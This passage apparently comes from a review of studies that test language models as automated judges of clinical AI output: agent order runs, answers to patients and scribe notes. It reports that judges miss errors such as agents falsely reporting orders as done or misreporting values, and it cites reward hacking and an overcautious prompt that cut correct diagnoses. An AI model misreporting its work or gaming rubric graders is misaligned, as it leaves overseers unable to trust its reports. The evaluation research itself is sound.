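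The other study, *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026), tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, with an error in one note of each pair. The models often flagged both notes. In about 70% of these failures on one English test set, the evidence they cited for the faulty note included the faulty sentence. A judge's explanation may therefore be worth reading even when its verdict is "safe", though reading it would take up much of the time the judge was supposed to save.

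### Does a larger judge do better?

The next table gives the results for each judge with the full record and the instruction to examine each step.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Δ | Top-severity errors missed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 4 |
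| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 0 |

Δ differs from sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate because it counts a correct run again for every faulty copy made from it, while the false-alarm rate counts each correct run only once.

Within each model family, the larger judge had the higher Δ. Qwen3 32B caught about as many errors as Qwen3 8B and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The larger gpt-oss model caught far more errors than the smaller one, but its false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 1% for the smaller model, so part of its higher sensitivity came from a lower threshold for flagging.

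Across model families, size was a poor predictor of Δ. Two small judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, had the highest Δ, slightly above the 120-billion-parameter model, although the margins of error overlap. Larger judges were not reliably better on general tasks either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of judgments. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion produced a statistically reliable gain, and only on two of the four sets.

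The smallest clinical judge, Qwen3 8B, caught all 12 top-severity errors. This is encouraging, but a judge that misses a quarter of such errors would still have about a 3% chance of catching all 12. Nine of the 12 were tenfold overdoses of potassium or magnesium, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge catches other dangerous errors.

### What the warnings would be worth in use

In the experiment, faulty runs outnumbered correct ones by more than two to one, a far higher share than a hospital would probably see. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and 1% are faulty. Qwen3 8B would catch 87 of the 100 faulty runs, but it would also flag 13% of the 9,900 correct runs, which is 1,287 false alarms. An expert would have to review 1,374 flagged runs to find the 87 faulty ones, a positive predictive value of about 6%.

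| Judge | Faulty runs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87 | 1,287 | 6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71 | 99 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78 | 297 | 21% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96 | 1,386 | 6% |

Gemma 3 27B looks like the best compromise among the small judges. It would catch only two fewer errors than Qwen3 8B and raise less than a quarter as many false alarms. Gemma's figure in the table is slightly below the 25% that Ghafouri calculates for the strongest judge because the table uses rounded rates.

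The 42% positive predictive value for gpt-oss 20B is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about two of the 193 correct runs. The true rate could easily be several times higher, and at 4% the positive predictive value would fall to about 15%. Mohammadi makes the same point about his 14-billion-parameter judge, which raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, its positive predictive value could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

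The assumed error rate matters just as much. The agents broke at least one of the step checker's rules in 25% of their 1,260 original runs. If a quarter of all runs were faulty, about 69% of Qwen3 8B's warnings would be right. A judge that is cheap to run but raises many false alarms may therefore be useful while a hospital tests an unreliable agent, and become a burden once the agent makes few errors.

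Filtering by the judges' stated confidence would not be a simple way to reduce the number of warnings. The prompt asked for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many judges gave high values alongside a verdict of "safe", apparently reporting their confidence in the verdict instead.

### Medical tuning helped on notes but not on actions

MedGemma 27B is a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, so comparing them can show what the extra training changed. Both had a false-alarm rate of 3%, but MedGemma's sensitivity was lower, and its Δ was 0.08 lower (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.14). MedGemma failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma and the other four judges flagged all nine.

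A lack of medical exam knowledge doesn't explain this result. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while Gemma 3 27B scored 74.9%. Extra computation at the time of answering helped MedGemma's score. Its additional text training used mostly exam questions, consumer health questions and about 200,000 synthetic questions. None of it involved checking an agent's orders against a patient's record, which may be why the higher exam scores didn't carry over to this task.

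On the clinical notes, by contrast, medical tuning helped. Zhang and Beheshti counted how often a model judged both notes in a pair correctly. MedGemma 27B did so for 23.1% of pairs and Gemma 3 27B for 10.2%, both below the 25% expected from coin flips. Gemma 3 did poorly mainly because it flagged most notes, including 79% of the sound ones. Medical tuning also helped in three of the other four comparisons between a general model and its medical counterpart.

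Four of Ghafouri's judges appear in both studies. For the notes, the table below approximates Δ as the average share of faulty notes flagged minus the average share of sound notes flagged.

| Judge | Agent runs, with the full record | Clinical notes, with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 0.21 |

The same small models were good at checking orders against a record but close to useless at spotting a wrong sentence in a note. The most likely explanation is the difference in evidence. A judge of an agent's run can compare an order with the laboratory result, while a judge of a single note must rely on its own medical knowledge to decide whether a diagnosis or treatment fits the symptoms, so additional knowledge is useful there. The studies also differed in the kinds of error, the prompts and the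 length of the judge's output, so evidence may not explain the whole gap.

Pakull and colleagues also had poor results with MedGemma, but they did not test Gemma 3, so they could not separate the effect of medical tuning from that of the underlying model. When comparing discharge summaries, MedGemma had the strongest bias towards text written by a language model. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, MedGemma changed its preference to the summary written by a language model in 32% of cases and to the one written by a human in 2%. A hospital should test a medically tuned judge against its general counterpart on the hospital's own task before choosing either.

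### Adding a rule-based checker

Ghafouri's step checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, can catch some of the planted errors without a language model. It checks, for example, that the agent has the right patient, that a required laboratory lookup came before the order, and that every order reported as done was submitted. The table compares the share of errors the checker caught with the judges' results.

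| Planted error | Six judges, average | Majority of the six | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Ignored result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| False completion | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 84% | 87% | 71% |

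The checker caught fewer errors overall than the judges' majority vote, but it caught some that the vote missed. It had no rule for wrong codes, all of which the majority flagged. The judges were weaker when an agent ignored a result or falsely reported an order as done, and the checker caught every such error. Combining the two raised detection from 87% to 97% without using the benchmark's reference answers. For every error type except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught all the errors, so the remaining misses must have been misreported values.

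Using reference answers, the benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors, but it passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. The order of steps therefore needs to be checked separately. Missing information in written answers and notes poses a related problem for judges.

The 97% figure does not measure the checker's false alarms. Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so it could not flag any of them. Rules can wrongly flag runs that solve a task in an unexpected way. Mohammadi tried a rule that required a fixed sequence of steps. It caught all 50 planted errors of one type and raised no false alarms on scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that had passed his other rules. A hospital would need to write rules for each kind of order and test them on its own agents' work.

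### Why six judges were little better than one

Pooling all six judges raised Δ to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to overlapping errors. Several judges were weak at catching misreported values. On average, a judge caught 49% of these errors, but a majority vote of the six caught only 35%, because the vote overrules the few judges that catch an error when most miss it.

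Models from the same family may make the same errors. Two of the judges were the same models as the agents, and judges caught errors less often in runs from their own family than in other runs. The difference disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the type of error, so the study gives no clear sign that judges favour their own family.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of judges from different families overlap. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information as k real ones:

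effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The best single judge, Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8% on this task, and the panel scored 72.0%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These were general language tasks, but Pakull and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from pooling judges of clinical text.

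Asking the same judge several times is even less useful. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3 judges repeated their verdicts on one test, each judge's errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A different voting rule can catch more errors, but a larger share of its warnings may be false. When Mohammadi flagged a run if any of three verdicts flagged it, instead of requiring two, detection of invented promises rose from 16% to 36%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of correct warnings would fall from 82% to 70%. Disagreement among judges can also signal that a case should go to an expert. For a hospital that can afford only one small judge, however, adding a set of rules is likely to help more than adding judges.

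### Errors that nobody planted

The planted errors were simpler than those of a working agent. Each faulty run contained only one error, the tasks were short, and the simulated record system acknowledged orders without carrying them out. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the overdoses were mostly planted in scripted solutions rather than in an agent's own work. Ghafouri also checked the agents' unmodified runs, but only with the benchmark's grader and the step checker. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this decision.

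Mohammadi did test judges on an agent's own errors, in a small sample. He had Qwen 2.5 14B handle 60 customer-support cases, and his checks found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The same model, used as a judge and told to check each step, flagged only 6 of these runs, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were settled, a kind of early stop that Mohammadi had not planted. The judge may have been more lenient because it shared a model with the agent. But if natural clinical errors are also harder to catch than planted ones, the sensitivities in Ghafouri's study are higher than a judge would achieve in a working hospital, and the numbers of errors caught in the 10,000-run example are also too high.

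## Missing information in medical answers and clinical notes

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about her sore knee, and a model recommends paracetamol but doesn't warn her against ibuprofen. Every sentence in the answer is true. If the answer had recommended ibuprofen, a judge could have compared that advice with a reference answer, the chart or its own knowledge. To find the missing warning, the judge must work out what the answer should contain and then notice what is missing. It is easier to catch an agent skipping a laboratory check, because a fixed rule can require the check in advance.

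Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in these audits. A lack of medical knowledge only partly explains why models miss omissions. In AbsenceBench, a general test that the paper also cites, models were given both an original document and an edited copy. They found most insertions, but their scores were 57% lower on average for deletions.

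### Incomplete answers to patients

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether judges can tell when an answer to a patient leaves out something important. They used two datasets:

- MedExpert contains 540 answers from five models to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians marked the omissions in each answer and graded their severity. An answer counted as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, which was true of 34%.
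- HealthBench contains health conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote for grading the answer. The researchers selected 1,281 conversations and had GPT-4.1, a commercial model of undisclosed size, check one answer to each against these criteria. An answer that met fewer than 75% of them counted as incomplete, which was true of 77%.

MedExpert is the better test of agreement with clinicians, because a model applied the criteria in HealthBench.

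Two of the three judges, Llama 3.3 and the medically tuned OpenBioLLM, have 70 billion parameters each, and the third, GPT-5 Mini, is a commercial model of undisclosed size, so none is known to be small. Each judge used three rubrics: a three-point scale for the importance of any missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist written for each question. The checklist score was the share of items that the answer met.

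The judges were poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one result discussed below. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, and reading a random 90% would catch about as many. OpenBioLLM did no better than Llama 3.3, but it builds on an older Llama model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical tuning.

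DeLucia and colleagues then added few-shot examples (sample answers with clinicians' grades) and told the judges to search for missing information. The table shows the results on HealthBench. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

| Judge and scale | F1 without examples | F1 with examples | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-point | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
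| Llama 3.3 70B, five-point | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B, three-point | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B, five-point | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

On average, F1 rose by 0.32 and AUC by less than 0.02. The examples mainly made the judges flag more answers. With the three-point scale, Llama's sensitivity rose from 4% to 47%, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to about 28%. Because 77% of the answers were incomplete, flagging more of them was bound to raise F1. A judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than any in the table, and an AUC of 0.5.

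Judges given a checklist appeared to do much better on HealthBench, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result as circular. The checklist consisted of the same physician-written criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to label the answers, so the judges were repeating GPT-4.1's task. The result does suggest that these models can check an answer against a good list. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklist first, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

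Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons often differed. The reasons matched fully in 24.6% of these cases, overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician's reason was a missing warning about dropping weights on her abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A hospital that revised the answer using the judge's explanation could add less important advice and still leave out the warning. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, compared the reasons.

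When judges using the three-point scale missed an omission, their explanations showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77% of cases. Few-shot examples reduced this share to 50%, but the share of misses in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. Judges also flagged gaps that clinicians considered inessential, which accounted for between 50% and 81% of their false alarms, depending on the rubric.

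### Missing facts in clinical notes

A judge of a clinical note can be given the transcript of the consultation, which contains every fact that the note should record. Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, tested whether having the transcript makes omissions easy to find. Their main judge was GPT-5.4, and they used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge for some tests. Both are commercial models of undisclosed size, so the results are not evidence about small judges.

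The researchers needed notes that were known to be complete, but all 98 clinician-written notes they checked differed from the matching transcripts in ways that mattered. They corrected these notes, added others from scripted consultations, and made copies with one change each. The main test had 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with a statement added or altered.

Judges scored each note separately, with the transcript in the prompt. The paired score is the share of pairs in which the faulty note received the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the paired score equals (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ is the paired discrimination used for the agents' runs.

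Across eight versions of the prompt, paired scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best version covered accuracy and completeness, used a scale from 0 to 10, and combined eight runs. Even so, on single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. A yes-or-no version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones.

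Changing the judge's prompt did little to improve its detection of omissions. One prompt that Composo used in production told the judge that omissions were not errors. Deleting this line left the paired score for omissions at about 0.51, and explicitly telling the judge to report them raised it only to 0.56. An automated search for better prompts produced no reliable gain at the same computing budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar gap between omissions and other errors, but one version flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the complete ones. The choice of model therefore matters, but it doesn't remove the problem.

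Physicians may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of each, so expert review would not find every omission.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

The most effective remedy was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. Fox and colleagues did this in five steps:

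1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. The average was 39 per note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for the absent facts. It can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that state it.
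5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For example, suppose the patient with the sore knee sees her doctor, and an AI scribe writes: "Right knee pain for two weeks. Takes warfarin. Advised paracetamol. Return if knee becomes hot or swollen." The list for this invented consultation might look like this:

| Fact in the transcript | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
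| The patient takes warfarin | Critical | Yes |
| Her right knee has hurt for two weeks | Supporting | Yes |
| The pain is worst on stairs | Supporting | No |
| The doctor advised paracetamol | Critical | Yes |
| The doctor told her to avoid ibuprofen | Critical | No |
| She should return if the knee becomes hot or swollen | Critical | Yes |

The program flags the note because the advice about ibuprofen is missing, and a clinician can see at once what to check. The missing detail about stairs does not trigger a flag. When the researchers let supporting facts trigger flags too, the method caught 59% of the notes with omissions but flagged 36% of the complete ones.

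The researchers also tested a single prompt, written by an automated optimiser, that told the judge to list the facts and then check them. It worked well only when the judge could reason at length.

| Method | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
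| Fact list in separate steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list in one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. But it flagged an omission only by giving a low score, while the separate steps name the missing fact. The separate steps are weak at detecting added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list, so a hospital would need another judge to look for false statements.

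Most of the gain in paired score came from asking for a verdict on each fact. On a smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. How the program combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so a threshold on the average caught only 7.6% of the omissions in this set, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate.

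Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions could still matter, because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a clinician in a hurry might not look.

The researchers also built their test notes from lists of facts extracted by the same model, which could favour their method. A cruder version with different prompts, in which GPT-5.4 extracted the facts, reached a similar paired score of 0.80 on the smaller set. This makes it less likely that the gain came only from how they built the test. However, it listed about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 99% of the complete notes.

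Deciding which facts matter is essential and may be the hardest step for a small model. Even two leading commercial models agreed with a kappa of only 0.18 when they graded the importance of the same details without written rules. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with written rules. Checking a note against a finished list of facts is more like comparing an answer with a reference, which small judges have done well, but Fox and colleagues did not test a small judge on either step.

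### How the method fared on real scribe notes

The researchers then tested the judges on 261 notes that three commercial scribes had written from simulated consultations. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. The last column below shows the estimated positive predictive value if 15% of notes have an omission, roughly the rate among all 565 notes in the collection.

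| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Cleared notes flagged | Estimated positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 29.9% | 9.8% | 35% |
| Fact list in separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% | 29% |
| Fact list in one prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 25% |
| Fact list in one prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 52% |

Both fact-list methods flagged far more notes than before, because real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones. After the researchers reset the threshold on these notes, the single prompt caught slightly more omissions than the ordinary prompt, with about half the false-alarm rate. That advantage could shrink on new notes, because they chose the threshold using the same notes they tested it on. Some false alarms may also have been real omissions that the panel missed. A hospital would at least need to set the threshold on its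 own notes before using either method.

When the separate steps flagged a note with a confirmed omission, they often identified the same missing fact as the panel (34 of 45 notes). Fox and colleagues matched the facts by overlap in wording, so the figure of 34 is approximate.

### Errors that no rubric item asks about

A judge that follows a rubric may ignore any error the rubric does not cover, as the judge of the Polish medical exams often did with errors outside the reference answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study took answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had a model introduce one error into a copy of each answer without seeing the rubric. The 13 types of error included omissions, wrong doses and missed drug interactions. GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 then graded the original and the altered copy with the benchmark's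 own rubric.

The two versions most often received the same score. The paired score, calculated as for the clinical notes, was 0.60 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two rubric items per question instead of 11. The errors were often serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs, and every review of a wrong dose or treatment threshold concluded that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care. Wrong doses and thresholds were also among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

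Farrow and colleagues also tested a small judge, Qwen3 14B, on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. The judge used two rubrics, a generic one with items such as "medically accurate" and one listing the specific facts that an answer should contain. The table shows the paired scores.

| Judge | Generic rubric | Specific rubric | Generic rubric, hard pairs | Specific rubric, hard pairs |
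|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With the generic rubric, the small judge preferred the false answer more often than the correct one on hard pairs. The specific rubric helped it perform nearly as well as GPT-4.1, as reference answers did for small judges in the finance experiment. But the test was unusually favourable because the model that wrote the specific rubrics had seen the research abstract behind each correct answer. The rubrics therefore probably covered the disputed fact far more often than they would in practice.

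Judges also make mistakes on the items a rubric does contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can give a medical answer credit for required information it lacks, and can keep giving credit after researchers delete the information. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several judges' pass-or-fail decisions on single rubric items with medical experts' labels. GPT-4o-mini, another commercial "mini" model, had an average F1 of 76% over the pass and fail labels, and GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, did only slightly better on the same items, at 80%.

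Adding known types of error to the rubric can help a model catch them. When Farrow and colleagues did this, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of invented citations and 62% of treatment errors on part of HealthBench. But it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

The researchers also checked each claim in an answer against search results. On 380 pairs the rubrics had scored equally, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. The researchers left omissions out of this test because a search can check only claims the answer makes.

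## Where judges and physicians draw the line between safe and unsafe

A judge that finds a gap in an answer must still decide whether it makes the answer unsafe. Suppose a patient asks what to take for a sore knee without saying which other medicines she uses, and a model recommends ibuprofen. One physician might call the answer unsafe because the model never asked about blood thinners, while another might accept it as ordinary advice about an over-the-counter drug. Automated judges also differ in strictness. In two studies by Koyar Afrasyab, a physician in Sweden, one was much stricter than the physicians and four were mostly more lenient.

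### A judge that flagged nearly half of the answers

The first study, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a prompt could stop models from giving definite advice without enough information. Four commercial models answered medical questions, many with clinical details removed. They answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. The main judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a commercial model of undisclosed size, so its results are not evidence about small judges.

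Three physicians reviewed some of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judge's verdict. In a set of 120 answers, a majority of the physicians found 6.7% (about 8) unsafe, while the judge flagged 44% (about 53). The judge caught every unsafe answer, but only 15% of its flags were right.

That set contained too few unsafe answers to measure sensitivity, so Afrasyab built another set of 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe. Some came from a prompt that told the models to commit to a definite answer. Afrasyab selected the answers by prompt and by what information was missing, without using the judges' verdicts. The physicians could judge 66 of the 72.

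| | Unsafe if most physicians say so | Unsafe if any physician says so |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6 | 8 |
| Unsafe answers the judge caught | 6 (100%) | 7 (88%) |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 21% |

By the majority standard, the judge had a false-alarm rate of 45% and a sensitivity of 100%. The false-alarm rate is fairly reliable, but the sensitivity is based on only six unsafe answers, and its true value could be as low as 61%.

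The table also shows that the result depends on the rule for combining experts' verdicts. Pakull and colleagues used the stricter rule for letters to cancer patients, counting an error if either of two oncologists had marked it as major or critical. They reasoned that a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary flag.

GPT-5.4-nano seems to have reacted more to definite language than to missing information. On diagnostic cases from one benchmark, it flagged 64% of the answers to the ordinary prompt when the case was complete and 55% when Afrasyab had removed test results, although a firm diagnosis is often appropriate when nothing is missing. The paper also words its definition of an unsafe answer in two ways, which may have added to the problem. In one, a definite answer is unsafe if it neither states uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. In the other, either failure is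 enough, so an answer that clearly states uncertainty could still be unsafe because it doesn't ask for the missing information.

A second commercial judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded 3,534 of the same answers and was far more lenient. It passed 1,147 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano had passed. Physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they reviewed and could judge. These results don't show that Sonnet is the better safety check, because the set built to measure sensitivity included only one answer that Sonnet had graded and physicians found unsafe. That is too few to estimate how many unsafe answers Sonnet would miss.

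The apparent benefit of the cautious prompt also depended on the judge. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers and by 13.1 points when Sonnet did. A sample of expert grades can help correct an inflated count, but a developer who relied only on the stricter judge might accept a prompt that made a model much less useful. On complete cases, the cautious prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 50% on average, and from 75% to 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded these diagnoses, and no clinician checked its grades.

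### Four judges that were mostly more lenient

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. In one, a woman asked for a three-month plan to treat mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without mentioning that important information might be missing.

The four models that answered the shortened conversations also judged the answers. Three are flagship models and the fourth is the mid-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash; all are commercial models of undisclosed size. A judge gave credit if an answer acknowledged the missing information, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, rather than answering confidently as if nothing were missing. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab graded 50 of the 200 answers by the same criterion.

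| Grader | Share of the 50 answers credited |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47). Afrasyab suggests that they may have followed different but defensible policies. One might expect a model to ask questions before advising, while the other might accept conditional advice with stated limits. If so, a hospital has to choose its policy before it can say whether a judge is too lenient.

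The clinicians sometimes rejected answers that all four judges had credited. Of the 31 such answers, the stricter clinician rejected eight and the more lenient one rejected five.

Some of the shortened messages were poor tests. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 answers, 14 could still be answered and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks. These flaws don't explain the judges' leniency. The judges' average rate of credit was 21 points higher than the human majority's across all 50 answers, and 29 points higher on the 28 answers to clinical questions with important information missing. However, Afrasyab alone decided which questions belonged in that smaller group.

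### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The wording of the two tasks probably explains part of the difference. GPT-5.4-nano's task was to find faults, and under one version of the definition, any of several failures was enough to fail an answer. The four judges were looking for good behaviour, and an answer passed if it showed any one of three kinds. An answer with one cautious sentence and a page of firm advice could therefore fail with GPT-5.4-nano and pass with the judges.

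Sonnet also judged the same answers far more leniently than GPT-5.4-nano did, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Even two versions of one model can set different thresholds. When Pakull and colleagues gave detailed rules to two versions of Qwen3 235B, the ordinary version caught 90% of the serious errors in the letters and the reasoning version caught 62%, but a larger share of the reasoning version's flags was correct.

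The human standard varied even more than the judges' did. Physicians found about 7% of answers unsafe in the first review set, while one clinician in the second study withheld credit from 30% and the other from 48%. The two sets of answers were different, and "unsafe" is a harsher verdict than "not appropriately uncertain". A hospital comparing a judge with its own clinicians should therefore ask both an identically worded question about the same answers.

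### Which criteria judges and experts agree on

Agreement also depends on which quality is being graded. Pakull and colleagues tested six judges, including the small models Magistral Small (24 billion parameters) and MedGemma 27B, on summaries of German nursing records. All six met the human benchmark when grading whether a summary was comprehensible, well organised and concise. Chance-corrected agreement was weaker on accuracy, at 0.45 to 0.68.

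The judges did worse when they compared two discharge summaries. Their agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts themselves. Their agreement with the experts on which was more clinically useful ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, compared with 0.50 among the experts.

These results suggest that judges are better at grading the form of a text than its clinical content, but there are exceptions. On summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, judges did worst on conciseness, with an average error of more than one point on a five-point scale. On the same summaries, one large judge, gpt-oss 120B, matched the human benchmark for clinical usefulness with some prompts.

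Pakull and colleagues found that gpt-oss 120B, one of the judges closest to the experts, gave a different rating from the expert panel 57% of the time. On the report summaries, it rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on average and thoroughness 0.48 points too low. Because of the direction of these errors, a hospital that relied on the scores could favour longer summaries and believe they are more accurate than they are.

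*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge, Gemma 4 31B, and found safety the hardest criterion. The model compared pairs of answers to difficult invented cases that clinicians had already compared. The table shows their agreement (Cohen's kappa) on which answer was better by each criterion.

| Criterion | Judge with individual clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
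|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit with the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |

On clinical soundness, the small judge agreed with clinicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, so it could grade more than style. On safety, clinicians agreed little with each other and even less with the judge. The paper describes the judge's agreement on safety as close to that between clinicians, but it bases this on a kappa of 0.31 from only 148 pairs on which the clinicians were unanimous. The comparison in the table is fairer because it includes the cases on which they disagreed.

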